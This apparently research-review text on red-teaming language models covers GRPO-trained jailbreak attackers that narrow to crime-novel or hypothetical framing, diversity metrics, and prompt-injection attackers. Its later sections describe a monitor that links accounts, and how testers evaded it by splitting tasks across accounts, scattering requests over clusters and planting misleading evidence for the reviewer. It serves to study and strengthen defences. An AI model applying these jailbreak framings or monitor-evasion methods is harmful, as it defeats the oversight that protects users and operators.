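Many of these attackers learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one harmful request, the target model answers them, and a judge gives each attack a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attack's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attack more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

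If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The formula does not depend on how the attacks differ, so four successes with nearly the same wording get the same advantage as four that use unrelated methods.

Suppose the attacker wrote eight of the prompts as fiction and eight as translation exercises, and that three of the fictional prompts and one of the translations succeeded. The advantages of the fictional prompts add up to about 2.3, and those of the translations to about −2.3. Training therefore tends to make translations rarer, even though one in eight worked. The next group will probably contain more fiction, so even more of its successes will come from fictional prompts.

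Equal success rates would not fully preserve variety either. The two totals would average zero, but one method would do better by chance in some groups, and a reward for success alone does nothing to bring back a method that has become rare. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so training does not push an attacker that always succeeds with one method to try others. The experiments below also penalised attackers for moving away from the original model, which should have slowed the narrowing but did not stop it.

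### Crime novels in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used GRPO to train attackers and defenders in a system called AdvGRPO. An attacker built on the language model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded against GPT-4.1 with a single prompt on 23 percent of held-out requests before training and 79 percent after. But the trained attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel and varied little except the phrasing.

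Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word or word fragment is. One adds a bonus to the reward when entropy gets low. The other, OPEFO, rebalances each update so that entropy stays roughly constant. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight prompts per request.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
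|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 84% | 73% | 84% |

With OPEFO, the attacker kept using crime novels as a setting. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancies, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A larger bonus made its text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring variety probably requires a reward defined over strategies instead of tokens. But they judged the new settings superficial by reading samples. A defender that has learned to refuse requests set in crime novels might still comply with requests set in a consultancy, so a better check would be to retrain the defender on one setting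 and test it on the other.

The defender that trained against a 14B attacker improved unevenly. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent. On a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for a defender trained with AdvGame, a rival co-training method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weakness, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, so its better result may be unrelated to variety.

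### Tava's measure of lost variety

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much attack diversity fell during training. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded only for success, and the defender was Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini. After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava averaged the distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same request. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is this average distance divided by the untrained attacker's. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, an ADR of 0.60.

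Three runs with different random seeds each included 24 attacker updates, with a defender update after every second one. In the final checks, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the attacker's first prompt beat the untrained defender on 85, 58 and 77 percent of requests, up from 4 percent or less.

In two runs, variety rose before it fell. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in one run and 1.66 after the second update in the other. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that training makes attackers more varied. These early attackers may be worth keeping, because a population that includes copies saved throughout training, as PSRO's does, could retain methods that the final attacker has dropped.

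Tava decided to end training after seeing that ADR in all three runs was clearly below 0.75 by update 22, and partly because of budget. Tava had set 0.75 in advance as the threshold for a meaningful loss. Stopping at a favourable moment can exaggerate an effect, but ADR had been falling for much of each run, with rank correlations of about −0.9 between ADR and the number of updates. The choice of when to stop therefore probably affected the exact figures more than the direction.

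Prompt length explains some of the decline. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer prompts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The uncertainty intervals then extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so the evidence of a loss is still good, though the loss may be smaller.

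### Six possible causes

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training. One updated both the attacker and the defender, as before, another froze the defender, and the third updated both but halved the attacker's learning rate. Each success rate in the table is the share of all attacks that beat the untrained defender.

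| Version | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing but not prevented it. The size of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then. The three co-trained attackers from the first study had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the co-trained version's 0.891 was unusually high. A typical gap between co-training and a frozen defender may be closer to 0.25 than to 0.40.

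Halving the learning rate also delayed the narrowing, but it delayed success as well. When Tava compared the versions at success rates between 40 and 60 percent, the slower version's ADR was 0.71 to 0.75, above the frozen version's and below the co-trained version's. An attacker that learns slowly may look varied only because it has not yet found what works.

Tava used these runs and the records of the first study to test six explanations.

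| Possible cause | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The defender blocks old methods, leaving few that work | The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender | Not needed for narrowing |
| Some kinds of attack succeed more often than others | Attacks whose closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded did 10 to 15 percentage points better than the rest | Present in every version |
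| The reward makes successful kinds of attack more common | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in 72 of 72 comparisons | Plausible, not tested directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks were as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The slow learner had only small updates and still lost 30 percent of its spread | Not the main cause |
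| ADR reacts to prompt length | Adjusting for length raised ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

Tava's preferred explanation is that some kinds of attack succeed more often and the reward then makes them more common, as in the example of fiction and translation. The lower variety among successful attacks fits this well. A random subset of attacks would on average be as varied as the whole, so the smaller number of successful attacks does not by itself explain their lower variety. However, the 72 comparisons come from only three runs and are far from independent.

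Evidence for the reinforcing step is weaker. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. In the first study's runs, attack types that were overrepresented among the successes showed almost no tendency to become more common in the next iteration (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the new runs, the correlations were 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. Tava also considered whether lone successes caused the narrowing, since a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. In the first study, lone successes' share of all positive advantage fell from 45–66 percent early in training to less than 8 percent at the end, but the attackers kept narrowing.

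The attacker also mostly stopped using methods that still worked. In the last four iterations, 83 to 88 percent of the co-trained attacker's training prompts began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, prompts with the most common opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the rest. If a defender learned to block only the most common opening, used in 85 percent of attacks, the measured success rate would fall from about 60 percent to about 8 percent, but someone who used the other openings would still succeed about half the time.

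All these results depend on one automated judge and one embedding model. If the judge wrongly counts certain kinds of text as harmful answers, the attackers may have converged on the judge's mistakes instead of the defender's weaknesses. Tava planned only the first 12 iterations and extended the runs after seeing those results, so the convergence at iteration 24 is exploratory.

### What ADR can miss

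ADR measures how spread out the embeddings are, which is only loosely related to how many strategies the attacker uses. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, compared prompts whose request and strategy they knew. The average similarity was 0.717 for prompts with the same request and strategy, 0.649 when only the strategy differed, and 0.347 when only the request differed. Tava avoids the larger effect by comparing only prompts for the same request.

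The same figures suggest that a complete loss of strategic variety would lower ADR only a little. The average distance between prompts for a request would be 1 − 0.649 = 0.351 if they all used different strategies and 1 − 0.717 = 0.283 if they all used the same one. A change from the first case to the second would give an ADR of 0.283/0.351, or 0.81, which is above Tava's threshold. Song and colleagues' other combinations of embedding model and strategy list give values between 0.71 and 0.78. The comparison is rough because Tava used another embedding model, but it suggests that ADRs of 0.5 or 0.6 reflect more uniform wording and longer prompts as well as any loss of strategies.

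In Tava's first study, two runs ended with almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62, but had different mixes of attack types. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 79 percent of the successful attacks in one run and 32 percent in the other, where three other types had shares of 17 to 30 percent. One run's mix of types became more balanced during training, from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common types to 3.6, while its embeddings moved closer together. These labels are crude, because Tava assigned them with the same embedding model and used only seven broad types.

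An attacker's prompts can also have widely separated embeddings while using the same strategy. RL-Hammer, an earlier prompt-injection attacker, earned a reward for prompts that differed in wording or embedding. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-Hammer collected this reward by changing letter case, rephrasing sentences and adding irrelevant text, without changing its strategy.

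### A measure for coordinated groups

Text embeddings would be an even poorer measure for groups. If twenty accounts post twenty messages within a minute in one campaign and post the same messages over a week in another, the text has the same spread in both. But a monitor that looks for simultaneous posts would probably catch only the first campaign.

A better record of each simulated campaign would describe how many accounts do each task, whether they swap roles, and how long the gaps between their actions are. It would also list the links, phrases and profile features that the accounts share, to show how well the group is disguised. It would give the campaign's miss rate against each of several group-level monitors, all set to the same false-positive rate. Researchers could count two campaigns as different strategies if these miss rates differ by more than chance, or if a monitor retrained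 on one campaign still misses the other. They would still need the behavioural details, because two strategies that give equivalent results against today's monitors may give different results against a new one.

Suppose an untrained population of 100 campaigns contains 50 bursts, 30 staggers and 20 splits. One divided by the sum of the squared shares is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 2.6, so the population is as varied as one with 2.6 equally common strategies. If training changes the mix to 96, 2 and 2, the result falls to 1.1, and the population keeps about 41 percent of its variety. This measure of variety should appear beside the miss rate for each strategy, because a rare strategy, such as the split here, may be the most damaging.

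### Rewards for new strategies

The simplest remedy is to reward attacks that differ from one another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from adding a diversity term to training. In one setting, with the language model Qwen3-8B as both attacker and target, the term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of request, raised it on unfamiliar ones and made the successful attacks more varied. In the setting that had given the best results without the term, adding it made training collapse for no apparent reason.

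Song and colleagues use a language model to label the strategies in each conversation, and they reward the attacker more for using those that are rare in its GRPO group. A second reward favours unusual content, after removing the part of the embedding that identifies the request. They measured variety with a separate list of 397 strategies. At equal numbers of successful attacks, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these strategies as SEMA, which trains only for success.

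The extra variety did not reduce success against the model used in training. Within ten attempts, Song's attacker succeeded on 98.8 percent of requests from one benchmark and SEMA on 97.1 percent. Against Claude Opus 4.6, which neither had trained against, Song's attacker succeeded on 71.0 percent and SEMA on 24.4 percent. Against GPT-5-mini, Song's attacker did worse than SEMA on that benchmark (20.0 percent versus 26.9 percent) but better on another (35.2 percent versus 23.3 percent).

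Song and colleagues reward variety only when the attack is reasonably effective. Without that condition, embedding diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the first-attempt success rate fell from 67 to 41 percent. Yao and colleagues' warning about players who learn to lose in unusual ways evidently applies to language models too. The reward is also limited by its reliance on a fixed list of strategies, because it cannot recognise a strategy that isn't on the list.

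He and colleagues build the list during training. Their system, PIPETTE, attacks AI agents through prompt injection. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring elements. A new success earns a larger extra reward when the dictionary explains less of it. The extra reward is 0.1 if the dictionary explains 90 percent of the success and 1 if it explains none. The system regularly updates the dictionary with new discoveries, so the attacker cannot keep earning the extra reward for the same one.

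To test coverage, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained injections from ChatInject, a kind of attack that none of them had trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 starting from Qwen3-4B and 0.35 starting from Llama-3.1-8B. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 and 0.77 from the same models. This is encouraging, but ChatInject is only one kind of attack, and PIPETTE had an advantage because its training reward was built from the same scoring method.

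The scores also depend on factors other than coverage. Scores for PISmith, another earlier attacker, stagnated or fell as its collection of successes grew. A growing collection cannot lose strategies, so a falling score must come from the measurement, perhaps because repeated strategies displace rare ones from the dictionary.

A more varied attacker is most useful if it leads to a better defence. In experiments by He and colleagues, PISmith compromised 69 percent of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer compromised only 33 percent. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the agent gave in to the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks on 47.5 percent of test tasks, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but with only 40 test tasks, the differences in those three came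 down to one or two tasks each. An attacker's high success rate in training doesn't guarantee a strong defence, but these results don't establish that variety made the difference. Agents trained with PIPETTE gave in to adaptive attacks on one benchmark 0 to 10 percent of the time, but PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of its attacks.

### Searching by type and varying the start

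Quality-diversity search preserves variety without relying on a reward for it. The researcher divides possible attacks into cells by chosen features, and the search keeps the best attack it finds in each cell, so a strong method cannot displace a weaker one of a different type. To test finished defences, He and colleagues used a search of this kind that made 248 attempts per task. They considered such searches too resource-intensive for generating thousands of training attacks.

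For coordinated groups, each cell could be a combination of division of work, timing and disguise. Four settings for each feature would make 64 cells, and filling them would take at least 64 simulated campaigns, most likely many more. That would be feasible in a small simulation. However, the search would preserve variety only in the features the researcher had chosen.

Researchers can also give the attacker more varied material to start from. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues) generates test cases for AI agents by deliberately covering different harmful outcomes, sources of risk and sequences of tool use. It covered 2 to 2.5 times as many outcomes and sequences. That figure describes the test cases before the attacker refines them, so it is unclear how much of the variety would survive training with a reward for success. In IO-AI, at least some differences between starting attackers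 did survive.

### Whether different models share habits

Using several language models as attackers helps only if they have different habits. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, copies of one model with the same goal wrote very similar posts. Training the same model several times seems to add some variety. The three runs in Tava's first study ended with different mixes of tactics, though hypothetical framing became more common in all of them.

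There is less evidence on attackers that use different models. RL-Hammer stopped gaining coverage whether it started from Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, so changing the model did not prevent the narrowing, but the two attackers may have narrowed to different strategies. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, three models together won at most three more scenarios than the best single model. A more direct test would have several models attack the same requests, then compare the overlap in strategies between models with the overlap between repeated runs of one model. If the two overlaps were about the same, adding models would contribute little beyond extra runs.

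The attackers trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues and those trained by Tava came to favour similar tactics, crime novels and hypothetical framing. Both studies used Qwen2.5-14B and requests from the same benchmark, so the similarity might reflect the model's existing tendencies. However, none of the 20 successful attacks by Tava's untrained attackers used hypothetical framing, while 63 percent of successful attacks near the end of training did. This makes it more likely that the reward drew the attackers towards a shared weakness in their targets.

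Changing the target may therefore produce more variety than changing the attacker. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framing, while the most common successful strategy against Claude Opus 4.6 was to draw out instructions step by step. Attackers trained against those two models would presumably come to favour different strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose training against a pool of defenders but did not try it. For group-level monitors, the equivalent would be to train some attackers against a monitor that checks for shared timing, some against one that checks for shared content, and some against both.

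### From single prompts to coordinated groups

These experiments used single attackers that write prompts, so applying the results to coordinated groups is an inference. The main reason to expect similar narrowing is that GRPO's formula doesn't depend on what the attacker is doing. If one controller ran 16 simulated campaigns and 4 evaded the monitor, the advantages would again be 1.73 for those 4 and −0.58 for the rest. Groups might narrow even faster, because one success would reinforce everything the group had done, including a division of work that had no effect on the outcome. Even without training, the collaborating email accounts that Miao and colleagues simulated concentrated on three types of phishing.

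The comparison may also not hold, because a reward for evading a group-level monitor would encourage the members of a group to behave differently from one another. This would create variety within each campaign but not necessarily between campaigns, since a controller could learn one way to make twenty accounts look unrelated and use it every time. Researchers would have to compare whole campaigns to notice the repetition.

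Stronger retraining might also change the result. Tava's defender took only about 12 optimisation steps per update, and the attacker's favourite method kept working. If a platform fully retrained its monitor after each discovery, a favourite might stop working before it displaced the alternatives, though the attacker could then move from one favourite to the next. Tava's data cannot show which would happen. An experiment could test this by training several group controllers against a monitor that links accounts, with light retraining in some runs and full retraining in others, and recording the strategies at every stage.

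## Human attackers against a monitor that links accounts

In the simulations described so far, no attacker learned from a monitor that links accounts. Brown and colleagues had six human testers attack such a monitor for two months. The testers watched how it responded and changed their methods. Brown and colleagues also tested the monitor on simulated campaigns hidden in ordinary traffic.

### How the monitor gathers evidence

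The monitor clusters similar requests from different accounts and has a language model review suspicious clusters. It has to do this before the agent acts, and with hundreds of thousands of conversations on record, comparing each new request with every earlier one would take too long. The monitor therefore compares the new request's embedding only with the average embedding of each cluster. If the nearest average is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.

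A joint review starts when a single request scores high, but not high enough to be refused outright, or when a cluster keeps receiving suspicious requests from different accounts. The cluster's scores must have a high enough total, and several must be fairly high individually, so a large number of nearly innocent requests won't start a review.

The reviewing model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, each labelled with the session it came from. Under its instructions, it treats a pattern that recurs across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It then allows or refuses the new request. For about 99 percent of requests, the whole process takes little longer than an ordinary monitor would.

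### Simulated campaigns in ordinary traffic

Brown and colleagues adapted their simulated attacker from ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents that Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A supervising model receives a computer security exercise, divides it into small tasks, and gives each task to a separate agent whose instructions omit the overall aim. The monitor sees only these agents' conversations.

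This division of work greatly helps a weak supervisor. The model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard exercises alone, but 37 percent of them with ten helpers running on the stronger GPT-5.2. With 20 helpers, it solved only 20 percent. Dividing a job more finely may therefore make the attacker less successful, but there were only ten exercises, so the drop amounts to fewer than two of them.

Brown and colleagues then mixed the campaigns into a much larger number of innocent conversations. They compared their monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time, using the same language model as the judge in both.

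| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 85.0% | 4.30% |

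The monitor did better at both traffic levels when it linked conversations, and it caught campaigns about 30 percent earlier. The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the linking monitor caught the same share of campaigns with fewer than half as many false alarms. Even so, in a run with 272 harmful and 27,200 innocent conversations, a false-positive rate of 4.30 percent means refusing about 1,170 innocent ones. Brown and colleagues report that the linking monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows. The table does not show this clearly because the comparisons at the two traffic levels use different false-positive rates.

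It is also unclear how strong the ordinary monitor is. In another experiment in the same paper, it caught only about 20 percent of distributed campaigns at modest false-positive rates, compared with 75 percent here. The two experiments may use different definitions of a catch.

The traffic experiment provides little evidence about strategic diversity. Its 50 campaigns used different exercises but the same supervisor, the same kind of helper and the same general method of dividing the work. Brown and colleagues repeated the test five times with new samples of innocent traffic but the same attacks. The 11-point gain at the higher traffic level corresponds to five or six of the 50 campaigns, all from one family.

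### Six people with full access

The six testers, at least some of whom also co-wrote the paper, made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could look up scores and clusters, compare several attempts side by side, and clear the monitor's memory. Their targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not, so a successful attacker would have gained something from using the stronger model.

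In a discussion afterwards, the team identified four types of attack. Testers divided a harmful task among accounts, divided it within one conversation, presented it as ordinary technical work, or planted misleading evidence for the reviewing model to read. Human testers can add attacks that simulations leave out, such as the last of these. The simulated campaigns in the traffic experiment divided and disguised their work but never tried to mislead the reviewer, and the accounts in IO-AI have no action that would let them try.

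The exercise also exposed two weaknesses in the monitor. Superficial changes to related requests could scatter them over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the joint review. If a review starts when a cluster's total exceeds 1.2, as in the earlier example, six requests that score 0.3 each trigger a review when they fall in one cluster, with a total of 1.8, but not when they are split evenly between two, with a total of 0.9 in each. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to combine evidence from several related clusters.

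The other weakness harmed innocent users, because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. A test that counted only successful evasions would not have revealed this problem. The revised monitor removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious requests.

Brown and colleagues don't report how much these changes improved the monitor. They give catch rates for two of the four families: 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent) for planted evidence and all 29 sessions for tasks divided within one conversation. Those 29 sessions came from at most six people, and even if they were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent. The paper gives no overall catch rate for tasks divided among accounts, the attack the monitor was built to detect. The testers also attacked successive versions of the monitor, so a catch rate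 for the whole exercise may not apply to the final version.

### Why repetition gives attackers away

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for divided campaigns, but found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, in which one person tries to talk a model into a harmful task. Testers who were refused usually tried a variant of the same attack, often under a new identity. The variants were close to one another, so each one added to the evidence against the next. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

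Linking accounts gives the defender an advantage that single-conversation monitors don't provide. An adaptive attacker has to make attempts to learn, and each attempt leaves a trace that a new account doesn't erase. The attacker can avoid being linked to earlier attempts by changing methods completely after each failure, but then learns less about why each method failed.

The same effect can make a monitor look much stronger in a simulation than it is. Suppose each of 100 simulated campaigns makes four requests that score 0.2 each, and a review again starts above 1.2. A single campaign totals 0.8 and passes. If all 100 campaigns use the same disguise and fall into one cluster, the first passes, the second triggers a review at its third request, and every later campaign enters a cluster that is already over the threshold. If the reviewing model recognises the attack each time, the miss rate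 is 1 percent. If the campaigns instead use 100 unrelated disguises and form 100 clusters, they all pass, and the miss rate is 100 percent, even though each request has the same score as before.

Attackers trained only for success tend to become more alike, so their result would probably be closer to the first one. Researchers could check for this by measuring the miss rate twice, once with the monitor's memory carried over between campaigns and once with it cleared before each campaign. In the example, clearing the memory would raise the miss rate from 1 to 100 percent even if every campaign used the same disguise. The 1 percent figure would be relevant only if real operators repeated themselves or copied one another as much as the simulated ones did.

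People do reuse attacks that work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 language models. They found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks, and four of these groups each came from one person. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But the competition had no monitor that linked attempts, so participants faced no penalty for reusing a successful attack. They might have varied their attacks more against the monitor built by Brown and colleagues.

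### What six people can show about range

Six people are enough to find common strategies but not rare ones. If one capable attacker in ten would think of a certain strategy, there is a 53 percent chance that none of six independent testers would (0.9⁶). About 39 percent of attackers would have to think of a strategy for there to be a 95 percent chance that at least one tester finds it. The testers' 100,000 attempts do little to improve these odds, because one person's thousandth attempt is likely to resemble the earlier ones. People from the same research group probably also think more alike than six strangers would.

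With 464 independent people, the same calculation gives a 95 percent chance of finding a strategy that only about one attacker in 155 would think of. But Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the competition was equivalent to one with fewer than 464 independent attackers.

The number of strategies counted also depends on how analysts sort them. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to write more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies, grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The four families in the study by Brown and colleagues are broader categories, so the difference between 27 and 4 does not show that the competition produced nearly seven times as much variety.

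A study of professional security testers gives a better idea of how much a small group leaves out. Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers, for up to ten hours each. They submitted 69 valid findings covering 49 different weaknesses. Most of the group found the same two weaknesses, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

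These figures allow a rough Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next valid finding would be new. If at least six people found each of the two common weaknesses, the remaining 47 account for at most 57 findings. At most ten of those can be repeats, so at least 37 weaknesses were each found by only one person. The estimate is therefore at least 37/69, or 54 percent, which suggests that the ten professionals had not come close to finding everything people could find. However, part of this variety came from the size of the network, and a weakness in a computer is not the same as a strategy for evading a monitor.

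The kind of task also limits the range of attacks that testers find. Brown's testers all attempted security exercises, and the monitor grouped their requests by content, so they had little reason to experiment with timing. They could also create new identities freely, whereas a propaganda operator may spend months building an account's history and audience. Testers facing a monitor for social media would probably have found different families of attack.

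### People compared with automated testers

Studies that compare people with automated attackers usually measure how often each succeeds. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports Dreadnode's study of 1,674 users of its platform Crucible, where people try to break the safeguards of language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand.

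Success rates differed by 22 points, but automated and manual attempts solved nearly the same number of challenges. In the per-challenge results, automated attempts solved 29 of the 30 challenges and manual attempts solved 28. The paper's text also mentions a manual solution to one of the two challenges that those results list as never solved manually. The comparison is uneven, because only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved automation, and only about two users tried automation on the challenge it failed to solve.

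The automated attacks in this study also involved people, who chose what to automate and, in 187 of the 347 cases, combined automated sessions with manual ones. Mulla and colleagues add that users were more likely to write a program for a difficult challenge than for one they could solve in minutes. Their results are therefore better evidence that programs help people than that automated attackers have as wide a range as people.

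Lin and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they put AI agents on the same network as the professionals. The better of two versions of one agent, ARTEMIS, made nine valid findings and ranked second overall on a score that combined severity and technical difficulty. Both versions got into an older server that every professional had missed. The professionals' browsers would not load its outdated interface, but the agents worked through a command line. Without hints from the researchers, ARTEMIS missed a serious weakness that required a graphical interface and that 80 percent of the professionals found.

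These two differences seem to come more from each side's tools than from its creativity. Giving simulated attackers different tools and possible actions may therefore add more variety than giving them different personalities. The agents ran on models from 2025, so agents on newer models may not have the same gaps. The test also included only ten professionals, and the university's staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

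More recent evidence suggests that AI systems miss many of the same things even when different companies build them. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents looked for weaknesses that had been introduced into code. The four best agents each found about three-quarters of them. If their misses were independent, three such agents would together miss only about 1 in 64. The three leading agents together missed about 1 in 10, and all eight together found only one more weakness than the best four. These agents were reviewing code, not attacking a monitor, and people might also have missed the hardest cases. But the result is a reason not to count eight models as eight independent attackers.

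Running one automated tester repeatedly can widen its range, though not reliably. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), pooling the findings of three runs nearly doubled the share of weaknesses that one system found, but the effect of pooling varied widely among systems built on the same language model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found a trade-off between success and variety. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 percent of runs, while GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56 percent but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A researcher who chose the attacker with the highest success rate would have discarded the one that explored more, although different paths are not necessarily different strategies.

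People can also design much stronger attacks than language models, even if their attacks are no more varied. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), fraud scenarios written by people succeeded 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent for those from the best of three language models. The people had help from fraud specialists, while the models received only a subject area and a difficulty level, so some of the gap may reflect knowledge of fraud rather than whether the writers were human.

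Differences in instructions are another reason for caution. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated exercises. People usually received an objective and rules about what not to do, while AI attackers typically received a role to play and a required output format. Feffer and colleagues then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions while keeping the attacking model and method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly. Very general and very specific descriptions of the target worked better than descriptions in between.

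These simulations measured success, but Feffer and colleagues also argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can discover. If a study gives people a broad objective and a model a narrow one, the effect of the instructions could easily look like a difference between people and machines. A fairer comparison would give both the same objective, tools, number of accounts and feedback, then count the strategies each found and the other missed.

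An automated attacker may be able to carry out some of the strategies it misses. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, and it then found each one at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for, not carrying out the technical work. Suggestions can help people too. In the 11-person study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), participants used automatically generated attack styles and personas as inspiration for their own attempts. Researchers could similarly give a simulated group brief descriptions of the strategies that human testers had used against a monitor. If the group then succeeded with a strategy it had never tried before, it would have been able to carry out that strategy earlier but had not found it.

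## Records of real campaigns as a check on simulations

Real operators have aims, budgets and deadlines that simulated attackers and recruited testers lack, so they may use strategies that nobody in a laboratory would try. If the monitor misses a single real campaign more often than anything in the simulation, that campaign refutes the claimed upper bound on the monitor's miss rate. A real campaign that resembles a simulated one is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the simulation covers one more real strategy.

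### A test by date

Researchers could test coverage by withholding recent campaigns from the simulator. They would build it only from campaigns active before a cutoff date, run simulated campaigns, and count how many of the real campaigns that began after the cutoff have a simulated counterpart. They would have to fix the number of runs in advance, because a program that combined roles, delays and disguises at random would eventually produce a counterpart for almost any campaign.

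The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a counterpart. They could require that the real and simulated campaigns divide, time and disguise their work in similar ways, and that several group-level monitors miss both about equally often. Suppose 20 campaigns began after the cutoff and 17 have counterparts. The simulator then failed to produce 15 percent of the later campaigns, but with such a small sample the true share it cannot produce could be as high as about 34 percent. Even if all 20 had counterparts, that share could still be 14 percent. The researchers should also compare the simulator with a simple list of old campaigns. If 15 of the 20 later campaigns closely resemble one from before the cutoff, the list would have done nearly as well.

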